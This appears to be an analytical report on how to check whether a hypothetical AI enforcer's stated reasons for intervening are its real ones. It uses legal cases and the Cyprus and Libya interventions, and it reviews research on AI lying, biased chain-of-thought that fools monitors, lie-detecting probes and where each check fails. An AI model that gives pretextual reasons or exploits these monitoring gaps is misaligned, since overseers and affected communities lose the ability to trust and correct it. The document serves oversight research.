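# Verifying that an AI enforcer's interventions are not pretextual

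## What a pretextual intervention is and what would have to be checked

Imagine several dozen self-governing communities that share one enforcer, an AI system with the power to uphold a few common rules, including a ban on a certain kind of weapon. The system disables one community's shipyard and announces that the community was building a forbidden weapon there. No one else saw the evidence. The other communities depend on the same system for defence and could be its next target, so they badly want to know whether the weapon was its real reason for acting.

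In this report, a keeper is a system like this, and protected communities are the communities it may defend and may also act against. The keeper's mandate is the text that specifies when and for what purpose it may intervene. No keeper exists. In the closest published plan, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) by the research group Forethought, a keeper would accompany every probe that leaves the solar system.

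Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, traces the worry about pretexts to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 defended wars to rescue another ruler's subjects but conceded that greedy rulers would use such rescues as cover. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, replied in 1758 that the doctrine gave ambitious rulers "numberless pretexts". Most governments have sided with Vattel. Goodman counts more than 133 states that had rejected a legal right of unilateral rescue in the five years before his article. He disagrees with them, arguing that legalizing such rescues would in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives.

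A pretext is a stated reason that is not the actor's real reason, though it may still be a good one. The keeper might have been entitled to close the yard because of the weapon but have closed it for another reason. This matters even if the closure was justified, probably because the protected communities need to predict what the keeper will do. A community without weapons is safe if the weapon was the real reason, but otherwise nobody knows who is safe.

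### Three ways a stated reason can fail

The simplest failure is that the claimed fact is untrue, as it would be if there was no weapon in the yard. The intervention would then be unfounded, but the reason would not necessarily be a pretext, because the keeper might have sincerely mistaken an engine part for a warhead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a man's paranoia leads him to believe in a bribe, so what he says about it is honest but not truthful.

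A harder case is one where the stated reason is true but didn't cause the intervention. The weapon was there, but the keeper would have closed the yard anyway. A well-known American example is *Whren v. United States* (1996), reproduced on FindLaw. Plainclothes officers in a Washington drug area saw a truck linger at a stop sign, turn without signalling and speed off. They stopped it, supposedly to warn the driver, and saw crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The traffic offences were real, but the defendants argued that they were a pretext. They wanted judges to ask whether a reasonable officer *would* have made the stop for the reason given, not just whether one *could* have, as the appeals court had asked. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the stricter test. It held that when officers have probable cause, their motives play no role in ordinary analysis under the Fourth Amendment,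 which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

Communities that ask only whether the keeper *could* have acted on the weapon will never catch a keeper that held the weapon in reserve as an excuse. The *Whren* defendants also argued that traffic rules are so many and so minute that the police can find a violation by almost anyone they wish to stop. Likewise, the longer a keeper's list of prohibitions, the easier it is for the keeper to find a true reason for something it wants to do anyway.

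A reason can also be real at first and later stop applying. Suppose the keeper did find a weapon, acted because of it, and destroyed it within a week. Two years later the yard is still dark and the keeper still cites the weapon. A check on the original decision would find nothing wrong, so someone has to repeat the check for as long as the intervention lasts. In one respect this failure is the easiest to see, because the intervention has continued after the weapon was destroyed. The keeper may answer that it stays to prevent anyone from rebuilding the weapon. That may be true, but it is a new reason and needs its own evidence.

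### What may lie behind a bad reason

An AI enforcer may be lying about why it intervened. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses the standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept as true. To catch a lie, a checker therefore needs some way to tell what the enforcer believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" for models whose beliefs researchers have no way to determine.

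Or the keeper may have wanted the yard closed and, for that reason, read ambiguous scans as showing a weapon. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reading evidence in a way that favours an action already chosen. It can happen with or without awareness, so the keeper may believe its own announcement.

Or the keeper may be honest and right about the facts but have read its mandate too broadly. Suppose the yard was building a large engine and the keeper reported this accurately, but sincerely took "weapon" to include any engine that someone could aim at a planet.

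A check designed for one of these can miss the others, as experiments on existing models show. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Overseers can read it for signs of a bad motive, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that even a faithful chain of thought can mislead if the reasoning is biased. They used rewards to train a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, towards certain choices, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more strained justifications. One was that a racist essay would help society by making people angry and so raising awareness. They then used a copy of the model without this training as a monitor. In a growing number of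 cases, the monitor caught the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the answer when it also read the reasoning. A stronger monitor was misled in at most 2 of 60 cases. That is reassuring for now, though a keeper would presumably be more capable than most of those who read its reasoning.

Readers of a chain of thought can also miss false claims in it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three AI judges to grade a model's analyses of possible security holes in code. The judges had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. For one model, the jury's exact verdicts were right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. The jury also accepted an account of a dangerous memory overflow that two human reviewers rejected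 as technically invalid. A keeper's claims about a weapon might be just as technical.

Interpretability methods read or alter a model's internal computations instead of relying on the model's statements. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate, for instance, whether the model represents its latest statement as true.

Probes can be very good at detecting lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probe separated them almost perfectly, though the visible transcripts had the same structure. But it was designed to detect statements that a model believes are false, and the paper expressly excludes statements that are misleading but true. Such a probe might well catch a keeper that knowingly makes up a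 weapon, but it would miss one that has convinced itself the weapon exists. It would also miss a keeper that truthfully reports a weapon but doesn't say why it acted, unless someone asks about its motive and it lies.

The overbroad reading passes both kinds of inspection because the keeper believes what it reports and has no ulterior aim to hide. To catch it, someone other than the keeper has to compare the act with the mandate, as courts do when they review officials. Under Hong Kong law, according to the legal guide CLIC, it makes no difference whether an official misused a power from an improper motive or by honest mistake. But comparing the act with the mandate takes the reported facts as given, so it doesn't catch a keeper that lies about a weapon clearly within its mandate.

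### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test changes the fact on which a stated reason rests and looks at whether the action changes too. In symbols, with A for the action and F for the claimed fact, it compares

P(A, with F present) and P(A, with F removed and all else held fixed).

The difference is how much the fact raised the chance of the action. Lawyers call a yes-or-no version of this measure but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, Justice Neil Gorsuch described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

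This usually stays a thought experiment when the enforcer is a person. In *Whren*, Justice Antonin Scalia complained that judges would end up speculating about how a hypothetical constable would have reacted. Engineers can in principle run a software system's decision again. Suppose the communities can put copies of the keeper through a faithful reconstruction of that night, 100 times for each version of events. They suspect it had another motive, because the yard had begun to build ships fast enough to escape the keeper. So they remove the weapon in one version and the fast ships in another. The table uses invented results to show how many times each of five possible keepers disables the yard in each version.

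| What moves the keeper | Weapon and fast ships | Weapon removed | Fast ships removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weapon | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Only the ships | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Each adds something | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| It needs both | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Either is enough | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With both removed, each of these keepers acts in only 5 runs. All five have the same entry in the column for what actually happened, so no amount of watching the real intervention would distinguish them.

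If the keeper responds only to the weapon, removing the weapon lowers the probability of intervention from 0.90 to 0.05, a difference of 0.85. If it responds only to the ships, the difference is zero and the stated reason is a pretext. If it responds to both, the difference is 0.40. Assuming that removing a weapon never provokes an intervention, 40 of every 90 interventions in this last case, about 44%, depended on the weapon, and the other 50 would have happened without it. Someone still has to decide how large that share must be for the weapon to count as the reason.

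Legal systems have drawn that line in different places. Gorsuch noted that Congress could have written "solely" or "primarily because of" into the employment statute but did not. One but-for cause among several is enough for liability, and since 1991 even a "motivating factor" can be enough. European Union judges find a misuse of powers only if the exclusive or main purpose was not the stated one, according to a ruling published by the archive CVCE. The just-war tradition tolerates mixed motives as long as relieving the suffering is a primary purpose and aims like conquest or vengeance are absent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*. A keeper's mandate would have to name its standard beforehand so that the keeper and its critics don't each pick the one that suits them.

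The keepers in the last two rows of the table are harder to detect. The one that needs both conditions enforces the ban only against yards it already wants closed, but it looks blameless if the communities only remove the weapon, because the difference is again 0.85. A keeper whose bias only affects how it reads ambiguous scans would give the same result. To expose either keeper, the communities have to remove the suspected motive and leave the weapon evidence unchanged.

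When both conditions are present and either is enough for the keeper to intervene, removing the weapon doesn't change the outcome. The weapon therefore looks like a pretext, even though it would have been enough on its own. CLIC gives the Hong Kong rule that a purpose is not dominant if the official would have used the power regardless of it. Under that rule, the keeper has no dominant purpose, because neither condition was necessary for it to intervene.

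Researchers already run small versions of this test on language models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, posed multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. When a model gives the hinted answer, its chain of thought often does not reveal whether it would have given that answer anyway, but the run without the hint does. Probes they trained on the results were better at recognizing answers changed by the hint than an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought. This suggests that reruns could help to build a detector for decisions that can't be rerun.

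Holding all else fixed is difficult. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose among candidates and name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile, then added a sentence supplying that fact. In one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The effect did not hold up in a second group of models, or when the first group had six candidates instead of four. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved choices more when Rastogi put it in the profile of the candidate the model had rejected than in the profile of one it had never mentioned. For the shipyard, this means that any edit to the record might change the keeper's behaviour, whatever its content, so the communities would need control runs with irrelevant changes.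 They would also have to agree on what takes the weapon's place, because comparing with an empty dock could give a different result from comparing with a dock that holds a permitted weapon.

### Four families of check

The available checks are of four kinds. Legal tests of necessity and proportionality assess how well the act fits its stated aim. Necessity requires that no less intrusive measure would have achieved the aim, and proportionality, which includes necessity, also requires that the harm the measure does not outweigh what it protects. If the keeper shut the whole yard when it could have sealed one dock, it has to explain why it shut the rest. Public reasons require the keeper to state its grounds, with evidence, where others can test them, which is missing in the shipyard case. Inspection of the model covers its chain of thought, its internal computations and its behaviour in reruns.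 Triggers are conditions, fixed in advance, that permit an intervention when they occur. They have to be precise, and they work best when someone other than the keeper can see whether they have occurred. One published threshold for humanitarian intervention is "large scale loss of life", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such thresholds are inherently vague about how much suffering is enough.

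## Cyprus, 1960–1974: a treaty right limited to a "sole aim"

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey kept a right to intervene there, but only to restore the new state's constitutional order. Turkey used that right in July 1974, after a coup. Within about a month it had taken more than a third of the island and rejected the constitution it had come to restore. Turkey's stated reason fitted the facts at first but not later, and the treaty defined the permitted purpose narrowly enough that we can tell roughly when this changed.

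### What the guarantors could do

Cyprus had about 440,000 Greek Cypriots and 130,000 Turkish Cypriots in 1970, according to *Policy Watershed* (Meyer 2000), a Princeton case study of Turkish policy. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece (*enosis*), while Turkish Cypriots tended to prefer British rule or partition (*taksim*). The 1960 settlement prohibited union and partition and divided power between the communities, with a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president who could each veto cabinet decisions. Greece and Turkey had worked out the terms in Zürich in 1959 and presented them to the Cypriots as a finished deal.

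In the *Treaty of Guarantee*, signed in Nicosia on 16 August 1960, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the independence, territorial integrity and security of Cyprus, and "the state of affairs established by the Basic Articles of its Constitution". If anyone breached the treaty, Article IV required the three to consult about the "representations or measures" needed to enforce it. If they could not act together, each could act alone, but only with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

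A guarantor acting alone therefore needed a breach, a round of consultation, a failure to agree on joint action, and the right aim. None of the treaty's five short articles names anyone to decide whether a breach has occurred, defines "action", or sets when the action must stop.

Each guarantor also had its own interests in Cyprus. Britain kept two military bases on the island. Cyprus lies off Turkey's southern coast, and Meyer argues that Greek control of it would have left Turkey surrounded by potential enemies.

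### A breach that lasted ten years

The power-sharing arrangement lasted about three years. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, announced that he wanted to change the constitution, and fighting broke out the next month. Between 21 December 1963 and 10 August 1964, by the count Meyer cites, 364 Turkish Cypriots and 174 Greek Cypriots died, although Turkish Cypriots were only about a fifth of the population. In January 1964 foreign reporters, British officers and Red Cross staff watched the opening of a mass grave that held 21 Turkish Cypriots, some of whom had been tied up and shot. Another 109 Turkish Cypriots and 60 Greek Cypriots died between August 1964 and November 1967. Many Turkish Cypriots spent the decade in enclaves.

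In 1964 Turkey threatened to invade Cyprus, but the American president, Lyndon Johnson, stopped it with a letter warning that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. Turkey mobilized its forces in 1967, and Greece withdrew troops from the island and recalled their general.

So Turkey could plausibly have claimed a breach at almost any time after 1963. The guarantee had done little for the people who most needed it, which is a serious point in Turkey's favour. But a breach that has lasted ten years can't explain why an enforcer acts in a particular week. A guarantor with a standing breach can choose when to act, just as the police in *Whren* can find a traffic violation whenever they want one.

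### July 1974

On 15 July supporters of Nicos Sampson, a militiaman who favoured union with Greece, shelled Makarios's offices and drove him out of the capital. Sampson declared himself president. The military junta in Athens was behind the coup, and Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard took part. This was clearly the kind of event the treaty was meant to address.

Turkey began by following Article IV. Its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, asked Britain for joint action on 16 July and held talks in London the next day. He also gave an American envoy, Joseph Sisco, a list of demands for Athens. He wanted Sampson to go, Makarios to return, neutral personnel under the United Nations to replace the Greek officers, and Turkish Cypriots to receive guarantees, including a land corridor from Nicosia to the coast under their own military control.

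Meyer reads this list as a sign that Turkey still wanted the 1960 order back. Most of the list fits that reading, but the corridor doesn't. The treaty guaranteed the integrity of the whole island, and a strip of land under one community's soldiers would have been new. The corridor also largely matched the strip that the Turkish army took in the first two days of fighting.

Sisco met Ecevit again early on 20 July and found that Turkey had already decided to intervene, according to the US State Department's *104. Editorial Note*. Troops started to land at 5:45 that morning.

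The UN Security Council's record of its meeting that day contains Turkey's reasons. The Turkish representative, Olcay, read out a statement in which Ecevit called the landing "not an invasion but an act against an invasion" and said it was Turkey's legal duty as a co-guarantor. Olcay then quoted the "sole aim" clause and said this had been and still was Turkey's aim. He added that Turkey rejected partition and union with Greece equally.

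The stated reason had fitted so far, but Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, reports that Ecevit declined to say whether he meant to restore Makarios, or whether Turkish forces would leave once they controlled the island. A guarantor that only wanted to restore the constitution should have found the question about withdrawal easy to answer. The question about Makarios was harder, since he had himself tried to change the constitution. Refusing to answer doesn't prove that Ecevit had another motive, because a prime minister in the middle of a battle may want to keep something to bargain with.

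The same day, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 353* (1974), demanding an end to foreign military intervention and asking the three guarantors to negotiate the return of constitutional government. It also requested the withdrawal of foreign troops, except those present "under the authority of international agreements". The Council did not rule on Article IV, and the exception allowed Turkey to argue that the treaty covered its soldiers.

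### From the ceasefire to the second offensive

A ceasefire began on the afternoon of 22 July, though UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force on the island, records new fighting around Nicosia's airport the next day. The junta in Athens and Sampson both fell from power on 23 July. Glafcos Clerides, the speaker of the Cypriot parliament, became acting president, as the constitution provided. Makarios said he would be back in a few weeks.

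The coup government fell while the intervention was still going on. This came close to a natural counterfactual test, because it removed the main fact behind Turkey's reason for intervening. If Turkey had only wanted to undo the coup, one would expect the landings to have slowed and the talks to have turned to withdrawal.

Turkey kept bringing in troops and armour, and by 29 July it had done so on nine consecutive days, according to press reports that Meyer collected. On 30 July Greece, Turkey and Britain announced an agreement that let Turkish forces stay until there was an "acceptable" settlement. According to the next day's reports, Turkish troops shelled and seized two more towns, Karavas and Lapithos, and UN peacekeepers who saw the shelling confirmed it.

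On 10 August the Turkish foreign minister, Turan Güneş, said further talks were pointless if Greece insisted on basing power-sharing on the 1960 constitution. Turkey now wanted two autonomous states in a federation. Two days later Güneş proposed dividing the island into cantons. Clerides and the Greek foreign minister asked for 36 hours to consult. Güneş refused, saying delay would endanger the Turkish troops.

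The second offensive began on 14 August. It left Turkey with 37% of the island and turned 180,000 Greek Cypriots into refugees. Turkish Cypriots in the south later fled north.

Of these dates, 10 August is the clearest point at which the reason stopped fitting, because Turkey then openly rejected the arrangement that Article IV allowed it to restore. Someone who trusted actions more than statements might choose 31 July, when reports of the two towns' capture came a day after the new ceasefire agreement. Choosing either date doesn't require knowing what Ecevit privately wanted. Each step before 10 August had a possible innocent explanation. Reinforcements could protect a beachhead, and a captured village could secure a road. Restoring the 1960 order also meant more than removing Sampson, because Turkish Cypriots had been shut out of it for a decade.

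The UN Security Council's language hardened, with little effect on the ground. On 14 August it deplored the new fighting in *Resolution 357* (1974). Two days later, in Resolution 360, it recorded its "formal disapproval of the unilateral military actions" and urged that military gains not prejudge the talks. Eleven members voted for Resolution 360 and three abstained. At the end of July, the Soviet Union had vetoed a proposal to give the peacekeepers more power to enforce the ceasefire.

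### Was July already a pretext?

The August offensive doesn't settle why Turkey acted in July. The Open University of Cyprus' *Introduction to the History of Cyprus* calls the coup the "ideal pretext" for an invasion that Turkey had long planned. On the day of the landing, the Greek representative likewise told the Security Council that partition was Turkey's permanent goal. Meyer thinks Turkey acted defensively in July and changed its aim later, taking advantage of its military position, popular acclaim at home, political turmoil in Greece and a new, untested American president.

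Turkey did not invade during the relatively quiet years between 1967 and 1974, so it probably would not have landed in July 1974 without the coup. But a guarantor that wanted partition and was waiting for a lawful excuse would have behaved the same way. Turkey's August offensive, which came after Sampson fell, doesn't show whether the coup was a reason or an excuse either, because Turkey already had an army on the island by then, which could also have affected its decision.

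Turkey's request for joint action with Britain slightly supports Meyer's view, because a British force on the island would have been an obstacle to partition. But Meyer allows that Turkey may have made the request only for appearances. There is little further evidence.

### The legal dispute

The first disagreement was over the word "action". Cyprus's representative, Rossides, argued at the Council that the guarantors could hardly have meant to protect the island's independence by jointly bombing it. He said joint action had to mean lawful steps such as diplomatic protests or an appeal to the Council, so "action" by one guarantor had to mean the same. Turkey took the word to include an armed landing. The treaty's wording slightly supports Turkey's reading, since "measures" must be something more than "representations".

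Greece's representative, who still spoke for the junta, argued differently from Cyprus. He objected that Turkey had not exhausted consultation and did not aim to restore the previous order. He then reserved Greece's own right to act as a guarantor under the same paragraph, although Greece had helped to overthrow the government of Cyprus five days earlier.

Even if the treaty did allow force, the UN Charter may have overridden it. Kareklas sets out both sides of this question. Most older authorities accepted intervention under a treaty because the state concerned had consented in advance. These included Vattel, who had warned that a general right of rescue would supply pretexts. Ian Brownlie, a leading international lawyer, held that states could still grant such a right after the Charter.

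Opponents rely on peremptory norms, rules so basic that states cannot contract out of them. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when the parties conclude it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, gave the Charter's ban on force as a conspicuous example of one. Kareklas concludes that the Treaty of Guarantee does not expressly provide for military intervention.

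The August offensive needs a separate defence. T-VINE's *Why the second phase of Turkey's Peace Operation in Cyprus was necessary* quotes a BBC interview from that month in which Ecevit said that without the July landing there would have been new massacres of Turks and union with Greece in all but name. His argument explains the July landing better than it explains the second offensive.

According to MDWiki's *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)*, Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots argue more directly that Greek Cypriots had already ended the two-community state by 1964, so the August offensive did not change the state of affairs that the treaties had created. The Turkish Cypriots' grievance is real, and a return to the constitution would have put them back into an arrangement that had already failed them. But Article IV allowed a guarantor only to re-establish that arrangement, so if it was beyond repair,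 Turkey needed a new agreement to replace it.

### Cuba under a broader clause

The United States once had a much looser right to intervene in Cuba. Congress passed the Platt Amendment in 1901, while American forces occupied the island. The US government withheld its approval of Cuba's constitution until the Cuban convention added the amendment's terms that June. A treaty of 22 May 1903 repeated those terms. As Kareklas quotes it, the United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty".

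American forces arrived in September 1906, and the United States governed Cuba until early 1909. American forces intervened again from 1917 to 1922. The two countries cancelled the clause in a new treaty that took effect on 9 June 1934.

In almost any serious unrest, a government is failing to protect somebody's property, and Washington decided what counted as "adequate". A Cuban who suspected another motive would have struggled to name an intervention that the clause clearly ruled out.

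### What the narrower wording bought

The Cyprus treaty at least gave Turkey's critics a standard for judging its actions. On 20 July Olcay had to link the landing to restoring constitutional rule and reject partition on the record. Three weeks later, anyone could compare that statement with Güneş's demands.

The "sole aim" wording didn't prevent or reverse Turkey's second offensive. Turkish troops went in under this narrow clause and are still in northern Cyprus, whereas American troops left Cuba twice under the vague one. The wording of the clauses probably had little to do with whether the troops left.

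"Sole" may have been the least useful word in the clause. Every guarantor had interests of its own, and on the first day Turkey's government also spoke of ending decades of strife and protecting the Turkish community. Nearly everyone would fail a strict "sole aim" test, so failing it reveals little about any particular guarantor. The description of the result was more useful because outsiders could check for a president in office under the constitution, a vice-president with a veto, and an undivided island. A keeper's mandate would likewise be more useful if it described what an intervention must restore instead of insisting on a pure motive.

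### What the treaty left out

Each guarantor decided for itself whether its right to act had arisen. Rossides complained that the treaty's makers had expected threats from outside powers, but that two of the guarantors were now the threat. An AI enforcer that decides for itself when it may intervene would be in the same position. A mandate like this one would not disqualify it from intervening even if it had helped cause the breach.

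The obvious remedy is to require someone else to confirm the breach first, but that takes time. The Security Council adopted its first resolution five days after the coup, when Turkish troops were already ashore, and several members regretted the delay. A mandate could allow brief emergency action before anyone confirms the breach, but even brief action can make a larger one possible. Turkey launched its August offensive from ground it had won in two days.

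Because the treaty did not define "action", the parties argued about whether it allowed force at all, and it set no clear limit on how much. If Article IV had allowed a guarantor to escort the lawful president back to Nicosia but prohibited it from taking territory, Turkey's breach would have been plain by the end of July at the latest. But whoever writes such a list of permitted and prohibited actions has to foresee the emergency, and for a keeper they might have to do so centuries ahead.

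Finally, the treaty had no provision for ending an intervention. The agreement of 30 July made this worse, because a settlement had to be "acceptable" and Turkey could prolong its stay by not accepting one. The troops' presence also created new reasons for military action. Güneş, for example, cited their exposed position when he refused a 36-hour pause.

A fixed expiry date that only the other parties could extend would address both problems on paper. It would not remove an army or a keeper that refused to leave, but everyone would know the day its permission ended. Turkish Cypriots could fairly object that a deadline might have returned them to the conditions of 1964, so whoever sets one also has to arrange who will protect the threatened community after it passes.

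## Libya, 2011: a mandate to protect civilians

In Cyprus each guarantor judged for itself whether it could act, but in Libya the UN Security Council decided first. On 17 March 2011, as government troops closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorized other states to use force to protect civilians. Seven months later the government had fallen and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was dead. People still dispute whether the interveners protected civilians or used civilian protection as an excuse to overthrow a government, partly because the mandate's wording fits both accounts.

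### What Resolution 1973 allowed

The Council had first tried measures short of force. On 26 February it imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and his family, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. The attacks continued, so it adopted Resolution 1973, whose full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). Paragraph 4 let states take "all necessary measures", the usual diplomatic phrase for force, to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack". It ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form" anywhere in Libya. Other paragraphs banned flights over the country and let states enforce the ban.

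States had to notify the Secretary-General before acting and tell him immediately afterward what they had done. They also had to supply a concept of operations, an outline of how they planned to enforce the flight ban, but the resolution did not require one for the much broader power to protect civilians. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within a week and then every month, but nobody was responsible for judging whether a particular air strike had protected anyone.

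Such reports can still be evidence of motive. Goodman cites a 1986 ruling in which the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to report its use of force may indicate whether it believed it was defending itself. A missing report can expose only a careless pretext, though, because a state can report every strike on time and leave out why it chose the target.

The resolution also set no expiry date for the use of force, although it gave its panel of sanctions experts a one-year term. The Council could have ended the campaign early only by passing another resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed.

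Ten members voted in favour. Four of them, Britain, France, Lebanon and the United States, had sponsored the text. Bruxelles2's *The UN Security Council votes on Libya. Live Reflections (Shift4)* (2011) lists the other six as Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Gabon, Nigeria, Portugal and South Africa. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. China said it had not blocked the resolution because it gave great weight to the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

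The abstainers' worries look fairly farsighted now. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. India objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information, before the UN's envoy had reported. Germany warned of a long conflict and large-scale loss of life, and Brazil feared that force would do "more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to protect.

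Even that evening, diplomats gave different accounts of the resolution's purpose. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, said it was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide Libya's future. Germany's ambassador, Peter Wittig, said the Council also intended to tell Gaddafi that he must give up power immediately. The resolution does not demand this. It calls for a ceasefire and for dialogue leading to political reforms, which suggests that the Council expected somebody to negotiate with the existing government.

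### From Benghazi to Sirte

On 19 March French aircraft hit government vehicles outside Benghazi, and American and British missiles struck Libya's air defences. The advance on the city stopped. According to the United Nations' *The situation in Libya*, the Secretary-General told the Council five days later that the flight ban was effectively in place. He added that there was no evidence of the ceasefire that Libya had repeatedly claimed to have declared. NATO took over the whole operation at the end of March.

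In mid-April NATO's foreign ministers set three conditions for stopping. The government had to end its attacks and threats against civilians, withdraw its forces from the towns they had entered or besieged, and let in aid. Outsiders could have checked at least the last two, and Gaddafi could have met all three without leaving office. But within about a day Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy published a joint article saying that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to keep operating as long as he was in power.

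The two sides never reached a settlement, so we don't know which condition NATO would have followed. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks, but the rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave power. In May the UN envoy reported that both sides were ready for a ceasefire, but on different terms. In June the African Union's committee on Libya told the Council that others had marginalized it in a conflict that concerned Africa first.

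Tripoli fell in late August, and NATO kept bombing for two more months while Gaddafi's supporters held out in Sirte and elsewhere. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebel fighters then caught and killed him. The Council ended the authorization on 31 October.

Critics picked out several acts as going beyond the mandate, but the interveners could find something in the wording to defend each of them.

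| What the interveners did | The objection | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed command sites in Tripoli, killing one of Gaddafi's sons on 30 April | They were trying to kill the leader, far from any threatened town | Commanders in the capital were directing attacks on civilians |
| Armed and advised rebels, as France and Qatar later admitted | They broke the arms embargo and took a side in a civil war | Paragraph 4 applied "notwithstanding" the embargo, and advisers are not an occupation force |
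| Gave air support to rebel offensives | The rebels were now the attackers | Government forces still threatened civilians elsewhere |
| Kept bombing after Tripoli fell | The government could no longer threaten most of the country | Loyalist troops still held towns |

A better indication of NATO's aim is whether it also protected civilians from the rebels. This is a rough version of the counterfactual test, because the danger is the same but someone else is causing it. Early in the campaign, NATO warned the rebels that it would bomb them too if they attacked civilians. In August, militias from Misrata drove out the entire population of Tawergha, a town of at least 30,000 people that had sided with Gaddafi. In the autumn, rebel forces shelled Sirte while civilians were still inside. NATO did not bomb the rebels to stop either attack. This is evidence against NATO's stated purpose, but it is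 not decisive, because aircraft can stop a column of tanks much more easily than militiamen emptying a town.

### What the British inquiry found

In a September 2016 report on Britain's part in the war, the Foreign Affairs Committee of the UK House of Commons concluded that the British government had not verified the threat to civilians and had taken parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value. The committee accepted that he had threatened people who took up arms against him, but found that the available evidence did not support the claim that he would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi.

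Its evidence was mostly about what Gaddafi's forces had done elsewhere. They had retaken other towns, including Ajdabiya, without attacking civilians on a large scale. In Misrata, where fighting was heavy, only about 3% of the wounded in early hospital figures were women and children, which suggested that government troops were mainly shooting at fighters. On the day of the UN vote, Gaddafi had told the rebels in Benghazi that those who laid down their weapons would be safe, as others had been before them.

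This is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but I would not call it strong evidence that Benghazi was safe.

Benghazi was the centre of the revolt, so Gaddafi may have planned to treat it more harshly than Ajdabiya. The Foreign Office replied that he was unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. The rescue makes the question harder to settle, because stopping an attack removes the best evidence of what it would have been. A keeper that acted early would create the same problem, so it would need to deposit its evidence with someone else before acting.

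The committee's second finding, which holds however serious the threat was, is that by the summer a limited intervention had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. If the aim was to protect Benghazi, the committee found, the coalition had achieved this within 24 hours. General David Richards, the former head of Britain's armed forces, told the committee that the aim of protecting civilians had turned almost unavoidably into regime change.

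### Could civilians be safe while Gaddafi ruled?

The interveners replied that protecting civilians meant removing Gaddafi. His government had announced ceasefires that it did not keep, and it was besieging Misrata. On 27 June the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest for crimes against humanity. If NATO had stopped in March, the people who had rebelled would have faced his security services, perhaps for years.

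This reply is serious, but it has no obvious limit. Almost any government that has attacked its own people might do so again, so a power to remove every such threat would allow interveners to overthrow almost any of these governments. Removing Gaddafi did not make civilians safe either. Militias kept their weapons, and a second civil war began in 2014. The interveners could not have known this in 2011, although Germany and Brazil had warned of a similar outcome.

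The resolution's wording doesn't settle the dispute because both sides can accept it. If "threat of attack" means troops approaching a town, the threat to Benghazi ended in March, and only a few days of bombing were "necessary". If it means a government that is able and willing to attack, the threat lasted as long as the government did, and a change of regime was necessary. Unlike the Cyprus treaty, which described the constitutional order that a guarantor had to restore, Resolution 1973 described no end state, and it excluded only one method, occupation. A keeper with a mandate to protect communities "under threat" would have the same freedom unless the text specified what counts as a threat and what would show that it was over.

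### Brazil's attempt to add monitoring

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, proposed a remedy at the UN in September 2011. She called it "responsibility while protecting", after the "responsibility to protect", a principle on mass atrocities that UN members had endorsed in 2005. In November Brazil circulated a note with nine principles:

1. Prevention is the best policy.
2. States must exhaust peaceful means of protecting civilians.
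3. Only the Security Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly may authorize force.
4. Each authorization must have legal, operational and time limits, and interveners must respect its letter and spirit.
5. Force must cause as little violence and instability as possible, and never more harm than it prevents.
6. Action must be judicious, proportionate and confined to the Council's objectives.
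7. These rules apply from the first resolution until a new one suspends the authorization.
8. The Council needs better procedures to monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions.
9. The Council must hold those who use force to account.

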